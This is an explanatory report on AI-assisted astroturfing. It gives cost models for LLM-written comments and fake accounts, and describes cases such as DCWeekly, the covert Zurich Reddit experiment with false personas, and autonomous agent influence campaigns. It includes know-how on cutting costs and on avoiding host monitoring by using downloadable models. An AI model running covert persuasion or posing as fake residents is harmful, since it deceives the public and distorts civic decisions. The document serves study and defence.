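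Hidden campaigns might well affect decisions by making officials doubt genuine letters. Suppose a council member receives 100 letters against a new road and suspects, after an earlier scandal, that half of such letters are fake. She may count them as 50. If all 100 came from real residents, those residents have lost half their influence because of somebody else's deception. They could recover it by attending a meeting or letting her staff call them, but this takes time. A company with a public affairs firm can organise this proof more easily than volunteers can.

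The net neutrality proceeding shows how fakes can be used against honest participants. Pai used the fake comments in favour of the rules to answer criticism from a commissioner who supported the rules. Those comments did nothing to save the rules and made it easier to dismiss people who had written in good faith. Fake supporters do more direct harm when they take up limited space, as Entergy's did at the committee meeting in New Orleans.

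Covert campaigns sometimes target advocacy groups. Boman (2023), in *Protecting Against Disinformation*, gives the example of Humane Watch, which ran advertisements against the Humane Society of the United States, an animal welfare charity. Boman describes Humane Watch as a shell for the Center for Consumer Freedom, which often attacks organisations critical of large companies. The advertisements encouraged viewers to turn to local adoption agencies instead, so they could appeal to the charity's own supporters.

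A campaign can also do damage because people overestimate what it achieved. Eady and colleagues suggest the Russian operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation that it had decided the 2016 election led some people to question whether Trump's presidency was legitimate. The researchers think the resulting mistrust may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

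## What language models change in cost and volume

The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, and much of their work was writing. A language model can now write a short post for a tiny fraction of a cent. How much that helps a sponsor depends on what share of the budget went to writing, which was small in several of the best-documented campaigns.

### A cost model from 2023

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of having people write every short social media post with the cost of having a language model draft the posts and people check them. The comparison depends on five quantities.

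| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster a person can generate and check a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | Cost of running the model to generate one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | About $0.01 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Left open | – |

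A handwritten post costs w/L. A checked draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC for the model, and the operator needs 1/p drafts to get one that is usable. The model therefore saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

The table below works through this calculation using the midpoints and assuming that three of every four drafts are usable. The second column replaces only the cost of generation. Companies charge for models by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the price of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those rates, a 300-token instruction and a 40-token post together cost $0.00005.

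| Step | 2023 values | Late-2026 model price |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a post by hand, w/L | 36.5 cents | 36.5 cents |
| Checking one draft, w/(αL) | 6.1 cents | 6.1 cents |
| Generating one draft, IC | 1 cent | 0.005 cents |
| One usable post, (w/(αL) + IC)/p | 9.4 cents | 8.1 cents |
| Saving | 74% | 78% |

Generation became 200 times cheaper, but the cost of a usable post fell by only 14%, because nearly all of that cost is the wage of the person checking the drafts. Even if every draft were usable, checking would keep the cost at about 6 cents a post. An operator saves much more by skipping the check and publishing whatever the model writes, at about 20,000 posts for a dollar. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would need a human reviewer, except perhaps campaigns of distraction, where the quality of each post hardly matters. Models are now good enough that an operator could check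 a small sample and publish the rest unchecked.

The inputs are rough. The wages and output come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, and the range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI. Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. On average, the model saved money if at least 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it saved about $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's releases that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had exceeded that number of posts in campaigns caught between 2018 and 2021.

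Companies that host language models can look for propagandists among their customers and close their accounts. In Musser's cost model, this adds little to a propagandist's expenses, because a worker can open a new account in two hours or less, and the propagandist can switch to a downloadable model, which has no such monitoring. If the downloadable model works at least 90% as well as the hosted one, and both produce usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

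### The net neutrality comments at 2026 prices

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million fake comments, or 49 cents each. Suppose a sponsor today wanted the same number, each worded differently. A comment of about 150 words takes 200 tokens to write, and the instructions describing the supposed author and the argument might take another 500 to read. At the prices Woolf lists, the whole set would cost the following.

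| Model | Price per million tokens, read and written | One comment | 8.5 million comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, at its April launch | $0.14 and $0.28 | 0.013 cents | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.015 cents | $1,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 and $10 | 0.3 cents | $25,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 0.6 cents | $51,000 |

The price is still falling quickly. In June 2026 the same job would have cost about $14,500 with the version of Luna then on sale. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists a further 50% discount for customers who can wait for their results, which would bring the current Luna bill to about $640.

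The industry's campaign would still have cost more than $1,300, because the money went to firms that were supposed to find people willing to sign. The writing cost almost nothing, since the contractors reused templates. Anyone who skipped finding signers could already submit comments in bulk cheaply. The college student on the other side used ordinary automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in 2017.

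Language models have made variety affordable. At 15 posts an hour, people would have needed more than 280 working years to write 8.5 million separate comments, and the work would have cost about $3.1 million even at the low wages in Musser's model. Nobody tried, and the repeated text helped give the comments away. A sponsor can now avoid that repetition for less than the price of a used car.

The other costs remain:

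- **Identities.** Each comment needs a name and address. LCX got about 1.4 million of them free from stolen records, so the expense falls mainly on sponsors who want real people to agree. A model can write an invitation to sign but can't give the consent.
- **Accounts.** The FCC's website did not require commenters to have an established account. Social media platforms do, and they close accounts that look fake.
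- **Distribution.** Sending a comment to an agency ensures that it arrives. A post on a social network may reach nobody.
- **Staff.** Someone still has to choose the target, settle on the argument and deal with the client, though software can now do part of this work.
- **Secrecy.** Penalties on the net neutrality contractors eventually came to about $5 million, more than the sponsor had spent on the comments. A sponsor also has to trust everyone who knows about the campaign.

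Software agents could make covert operations easier to keep secret, because an operation with fewer workers has fewer people who might talk. But operators who use a hosted model reveal their plans to the company that runs the model. In 2025 OpenAI found marketing materials, account biographies and a letter addressed to a US senator among the text its models had produced for operators it linked to China, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

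### What fake accounts cost

Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, so a person who wants a thousand accounts needs access to a thousand phone numbers. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications openly. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports average prices for the year to July 2025.

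| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. A sponsor can often avoid these prices by registering accounts elsewhere, because most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram tie accounts to phone numbers that others can see, so a campaign on either app needs local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were driving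 up demand, although open campaigning and election-themed scams could do the same.

Verification may also fail. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the buyer had to pay 26 cents for every attempt, including failed ones, verification would cost about $1.24 per working account at the lower rate.

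Even so, 10,000 verifications for X at the global average of 10 cents would cost only $1,000, which a company or a government could afford. The text for a first post from every account would cost about 50 cents in total. Keeping the accounts open and getting people to follow them is harder. Musser similarly notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content. Operators can also buy fake engagement to make a post look popular. A 2022 study cited in the Cambridge release found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views.

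### A propaganda site before and after

Researchers had a rare chance to compare a Russian influence operation's work with and without a language model. The operation's site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a steady supply of articles. Most of the articles were probably filler meant to make the site look genuine when it published a fabricated story, such as the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts.

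Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles word for word from a few partisan outlets and replaced the outlets' names with its own. After that date it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. In one, the model wrote that the article favoured "Republicans and Trump", as instructed. Others contained scores for the source article's importance, so the model may have helped choose the material as well. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, drawn from a nearly complete record of the site.

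The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using a language model. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing. Copying articles was already about as cheap as publishing can be, so the increase probably did not come from saving on writers. More likely, the model gave the site more articles to copy, since it could translate Russian ones and add a slant to mainstream ones.

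**Breadth.** Wack and colleagues used software to sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate each topic's share of each article. They then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share belonging to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics. It doesn't show that the site covered more topics overall, because a site with 28 articles on 28 separate topics would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that coverage broadened. A separate classifier found less American domestic news in October than in June and much more about guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

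In a survey, 880 American adults read an article about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change, then rated how far they agreed with its main claim. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible. Professional partisan writers wrote the older articles, so the model was roughly as persuasive as they were. However, the comparison used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject.

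The study shows that a language model helped a small operation publish more articles without an obvious loss of quality. It doesn't show whether more people saw them, because none of these measures counts the site's readers.

### What agents add

Astroturfing workers have always done more than write text. Like the South Korean intelligence officers, an AI agent can also create accounts and decide what to reshare. It can keep a record of what each invented person has said, read replies, answer in character and compile figures for its client.

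In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), even small models kept to their assigned personas consistently across contexts. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, describes groups of agents with stable identities working toward a shared goal, so that propaganda can run continuously instead of in bursts. Such campaigns have begun outside the laboratory. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts, posted and coordinated their messages with very little human help, though the results were crude.

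Running an agent costs more than generating a post because the agent uses most of its tokens for reading. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of posts, replies and its own history each day and writes 2,000, it costs 1.1 cents a day with GPT-6 Luna, or about $4 a year for each account. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, it costs 22 cents a day, or about $80 a year. The South Korean agency paid its civilian helpers an average of roughly $850 a year, and some people in the campaign ran 20 or more accounts. Running 20 accounts would cost about $80 a year with Luna and $1,600 with Sol, so Luna would clearly be cheaper than the helpers, but Sol might not be.

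Agents are also less likely than hired workers to take shortcuts, because a program can write the 500th reply as carefully as the first. Reporting may not improve as much, because if the client asks for posts sent and followers gained, an agent will supply those numbers faster, but they still do not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

An agent could help a sponsor most by finding an audience. *Channeling Augustus*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that success depends on whom a message reaches and when, and that agents can help by mapping which accounts in a community have influence. US Senator Mark Warner makes a similar point in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). This is plausible because only well-funded operations could previously do this work thoroughly, but a sponsor that knows whom to reach still has to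 get their attention.

### Distribution is the bottleneck

After the net neutrality report came out, Schneier (2021) warned that artificial intelligence could produce enough convincing comments to drown out real citizens. For social media, this assumes that people will read the extra text, but there are already more posts than most people have time to read.

Suppose residents write 100 comments a day in the neighbourhood group where Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer, is campaigning. Each member reads 20 of them, chosen at random.

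| Brightcup's comments a day | Share of all comments | Brightcup comments each member reads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 18.2 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 comments costs Brightcup almost nothing, but it less than doubles what each member reads. The extra comments would also ruin the group, and real residents would leave or complain. Adding volume helps even less on a large platform, where software selects what to show and initially ranks posts from new accounts with no followers near the bottom. Even the Internet Research Agency depended on ordinary users for most of its reach on Twitter.

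Early campaigns that used language models ran into this limit. In 2024, according to The Decoder, OpenAI described five operations that had used its models and said none had reached many people or drawn much engagement. Those models were weaker than current ones, and OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns but still treated their effect on public opinion as an open question.

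By contrast, one Russian campaign invested in distribution, using social media influencers to spread its stories. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, tracked 11 of the campaign's invented stories about purchases by Zelenskyy. Each contained a word rarely used about him before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count posts on X that mentioned both him and the word. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that in the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

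Eleven stories take very little writing. The 8% comes from a keyword count, which includes people who were mocking or debunking the story, and the researchers chose well-documented stories that had probably done better than most. The count also measures what people talked about rather than what they believed. Still, 8% is a far larger share of a conversation than unknown accounts usually get, most likely because of the influencers.

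In some settings, the volume of messages matters even if few people read them. An agency's tally includes every comment, read or unread, which suited the broadband industry. Varied comments also take longer to read than copies. At a minute each, 8.5 million comments would take one official about 70 years of full-time work. The agency could also use a model, and GPT-6 Luna would read them all for about $170. The model could list the arguments but could not tell from the text alone whether the people named had agreed to make those arguments.

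Search engines and chatbots are another such audience, because they can take in far more text than any person. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and chatbots. In November 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video. This shows that AI tools can spread a campaign's claims, although a single video is not evidence that they do so because of bulk publishing.

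Cheap text may matter most to sponsors who could not previously afford a campaign. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. If only the writing were free, Brightcup would save just a fifth of its $50,000. If AI agents also did much of the planning and ran most of the accounts, the price might fall to a few thousand dollars. A sponsor could then justify a campaign over a zoning decision or a school board vote, where a few dozen comments can look like a majority.

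## Experiments on persuasion and deception by AI-written messages

Invented comments can pass for public opinion only if readers believe that citizens wrote them. Experiments since 2019 have found that people often can't tell a language model's political messages from a person's, and that the model's messages change opinions about as well as human ones do, or better. But in most of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. In an eight-week field test in 2026, people chose what to discuss with a chatbot that had a hidden political aim. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of a single, openly persuasive conversation.

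### Early tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3

In October 2019 the US government was consulting the public on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, by Weiss, describes a test that used this consultation. Weiss trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on nearly 19,000 comments from similar consultations in 17 states, read about 2,000 of the comments it generated, and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. One was written in the voice of an invented social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho.

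A program on an old laptop submitted the 1,001 comments over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the government received. After 897 comments, the website seems to have blocked the laptop's internet address, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss later withdrew all the comments he had submitted.

Weiss then asked 108 people to tell the machine's comments from the others. All of them had passed a test with more obvious examples, but they were right only 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. The comments were short, and Weiss had already discarded about half of the model's output, so the result shows what a weak model could do with a human editor. A current model would need much less editing.

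In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer AI-written letters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote others modelled on them. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates for the student and AI letters, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023).

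Legislators answered the AI-written emails about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. The gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but not significant on gun control, health or education. With roughly 16,000 emails of each kind, the overall gap is unlikely to be chance, so some offices probably noticed something odd. One AI-written email began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Newer models rarely make that kind of mistake, so the gap would probably be smaller today. A reply shows only that an office thought an email worth answering, not that the legislator changed position or came to see the district differently.

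In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured changes in opinion directly. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. One of the originals claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans, who each gave opinions on four of the topics without reading anything and on the other two after reading articles about them.

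| What people had read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates the model's persuasiveness. The researchers used the same survey answers to choose the best articles and to measure their effect, so some articles probably scored well by luck, and a propagandist would have to choose without a survey. The other figures are more reliable and fit a later comparison of real articles from the propaganda site DCWeekly, in which Wack and colleagues also found little difference in persuasiveness. But people answered immediately after reading, on subjects that many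 of them probably knew little about.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Later experiments used a conversation instead of a single article. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to the model for an average of nine minutes, and rated the policy again. In an average version of the experiment, the conversation moved them 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

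The researchers varied the model and its instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing the replies most likely to persuade (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

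The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about six points to nine, equal to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. A sponsor could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a company's service.

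The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points in people's views, but more information also tended to come with more mistakes. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

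The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. In one version, a model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims. The errors are a risk for a sponsor because opponents can check the claims. A comment under a news story is also too short for 25 claims.

The 200-word message is therefore a better guide to astroturfing than the conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading its message, so the message alone moved people by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

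Other experiments have had mixed results on what makes AI-written messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the instruction to concentrate on facts, which made Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half.

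Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In the first of two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants, a 30- to 60-second video advertisement raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. A conversation with one of four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

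The chatbots had other advantages over the videos. They typically wrote more than 600 words, and people had to answer them, so the length and format of a conversation probably explain some of the gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its human experts also argued by text and had time to prepare and incentives to succeed, but the AI still persuaded people more.

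Chatbots can also move voters between candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested short chatbot conversations before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations moved people toward the candidate they liked less, and the effect was larger than that of a typical video advertisement. About a third of it remained more than a month later. The models made false claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that false claims were especially common when a chatbot argued for right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

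### Collecting signatures

Many astroturfing sponsors need names to list as supporters more than they need to change people's minds, as the broadband industry did in the net neutrality campaign. A chatbot might be able to recruit real supporters.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only completed signatures. Compared with people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points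 higher in the second.

Versions of the chatbot that changed more opinions did not collect more signatures. Concentrating on facts was among the best ways to change minds, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, the group Walker found that hired campaigners usually look for.

If a sponsor used such a chatbot and hid its own role, the signatories would be real people who had agreed to sign, so nobody could expose the campaign by telephoning them. However, the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, and a sponsor would have to find another way to start the conversation. Signing a petition is also easier than spending an evening at a council meeting.

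### The covert experiment on Reddit

In the experiment closest to AI astroturfing, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without the participants' consent. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise. The forum does not allow undisclosed automated accounts.

The researchers used several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, had a model judge them against one another, and posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, it first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In all, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments.

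The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected to the profiling and to the accounts' false identities, which included trauma survivors and counsellors. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The study's leader received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

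The timeline in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) shows that the experiment had already finished when the backlash began, although the paper's abstract says the backlash halted it. The objections came too late to protect the people involved because the researchers had told nobody on the forum beforehand.

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them:

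- In 43%, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a nationality.
- In 46%, it referred to the other person's identity.
- In 65%, it appealed to personal experience, which it could not have had.
- In 75%, it cited an outside source, such as a law or a report.
- In 93%, it disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 73% contained some agreement too.

Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts wrote in a distinctive style, but they did not compare the comments with human replies to the same posts. A language model coded the comments, though people checked samples of its work. The archive doesn't show which model wrote which comment.

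The analysis covers the accounts' tactics but can't show which ones worked. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and according to public reports, the AI accounts received between 6 and 12 each. Without a matching count for human commenters, those numbers don't show that the AI was unusually persuasive.

Still, the experiment showed how easily a model can invent a relevant life story. Entergy had to find people to deliver its speeches, but on Reddit a model can also post the message itself, and few readers can check whether the story is true.

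The forum was unusually favourable to persuasion because its users ask strangers to argue with them. The accounts posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, almost always one per discussion, and argued against whatever each user believed instead of promoting one cause. The experiment therefore tested hidden authorship but not the false appearance of widespread support.

### Why attention matters so much

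Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up. They built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups:

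1. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.
2. A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
3. A third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the range of likely values starts at about zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to a shift in support of about one percentage point from the secret instructions and 21 points from the open conversation.

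Most participants rarely saw the hidden arguments, even though the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

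The effect was weak only partly because some people never received the arguments. Among those who received them because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, typically in 54 words, while the open version used 212. Even so, people in the hidden group rated their chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

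A separate test in the same study suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can change opinions if people are certain to discuss the subject with it. The researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about social media and secretly told some of the chatbots to be positive about it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that change remained three weeks later.

Velez's chatbot had to hide that it was arguing for anything, but a sockpuppet posing as a resident can openly oppose the cup fee and needs to hide only who is behind the account. The figure of 0.034 therefore probably understates the effect of a sockpuppet's comment on someone who reads it carefully. Posing as a person may also help. Velez and colleagues cite research in which people found a model less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. They also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues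 in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

Getting read is difficult for both. Suppose Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer, posts a 200-word comment that moves each attentive reader by seven points out of 100, as GPT-4o's message did. If 3% of the city's residents read it carefully, average opinion in the city moves by about 0.2 points. If Brightcup posts it in a group of 40 neighbours and half of them read it, the group's average moves by 3.5 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* similarly suggests that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is when the goal is to persuade large numbers of people.

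Brightcup should expect less than seven points a reader, because the people who read GPT-4o's message had no neighbours replying that it was wrong.

### The appearance of numbers

In nearly all of these experiments, each person dealt with one AI. Astroturfing usually depends on seeming to be many people, but there is much less evidence on what happens when several AI speakers agree.

*Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes an older experiment in which three strong arguments were more persuasive when three people made them than when one person made all three. With weak arguments, three speakers were less persuasive than one. This suggests that a sponsor whose language model can write strong arguments might benefit from attributing them to several speakers.

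A few comments may not change many minds, however. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from their peers on subjects such as basic income and weight-loss drugs. Their opinions changed little overall, moving slightly toward the middle on average. The comments were not coordinated, so a set that all argued for the same side might have had more effect. They might also have changed what readers thought other people believed, as Zerback and Töpfl found with forged comments written by people.

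Researchers have started to put people in discussions with several AI agents. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a group chat between one person and three agents. In one version all three agents opposed the person throughout, in another only one did, and in a third the agents changed sides one after another. This design can separate the effect of a majority from that of an argument, but it leaves out the other residents who would join a real local discussion.

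Other experiments mixed AI agents with groups of people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied how groups settle on shared expressions. Groups with a large share of agents converged strongly, and the people in them became less resistant to the agents' expressions. People may give way more easily on an expression than on a tax, because an expression is much less personal. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a polarising topic. Over eight rounds, people and agents on a five-by-five grid chose and revised statements about it. Groups that were half AI ended up less polarised than groups of people alone. The result is preliminary, and it concerns ordinary participation by AI agents, not a coordinated attempt to push one side.

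Telling people that a participant is an AI does not necessarily remove its influence. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that joined groups of four or five people and raised arguments they had missed. In an experiment with 2,611 people, it broadened the discussion even when the group knew it was an AI. But people might react differently to a bot that argued for a sponsor.

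Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of coordinated agents could infiltrate communities and create a false consensus. This is plausible given what forged comments and single chatbots can do, but the paper doesn't measure it. Simulations with artificial audiences can't measure it either, because language models are poor at predicting how people's opinions change.

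In a direct test, researchers would place several undisclosed AI accounts in a real community and measure what its members came to believe about one another. Reddit users objected when they learned that a similar experiment had been run on them. Researchers could instead invite volunteers to a private forum and warn them that some members might be fake, but the warning would prompt the volunteers to look for fake members.

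## Recorded political campaigns that used language models

Officials, editors and social media users have already encountered AI-assisted campaigns with no experimenter to warn them that some speakers might be fake. These campaigns have no comparison group, so they are poor evidence of how many people AI can persuade, but they are better evidence of which tasks operators give to a model and which they still give to people. In the best-known American case, it is not certain that anyone used AI.

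### 20,000 emails to an air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules to shift the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. On 6 June 2025 the district's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

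The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer when the *Los Angeles Times* asked who paid for the emails, and his firm's connection to Sempra doesn't show that Sempra did.

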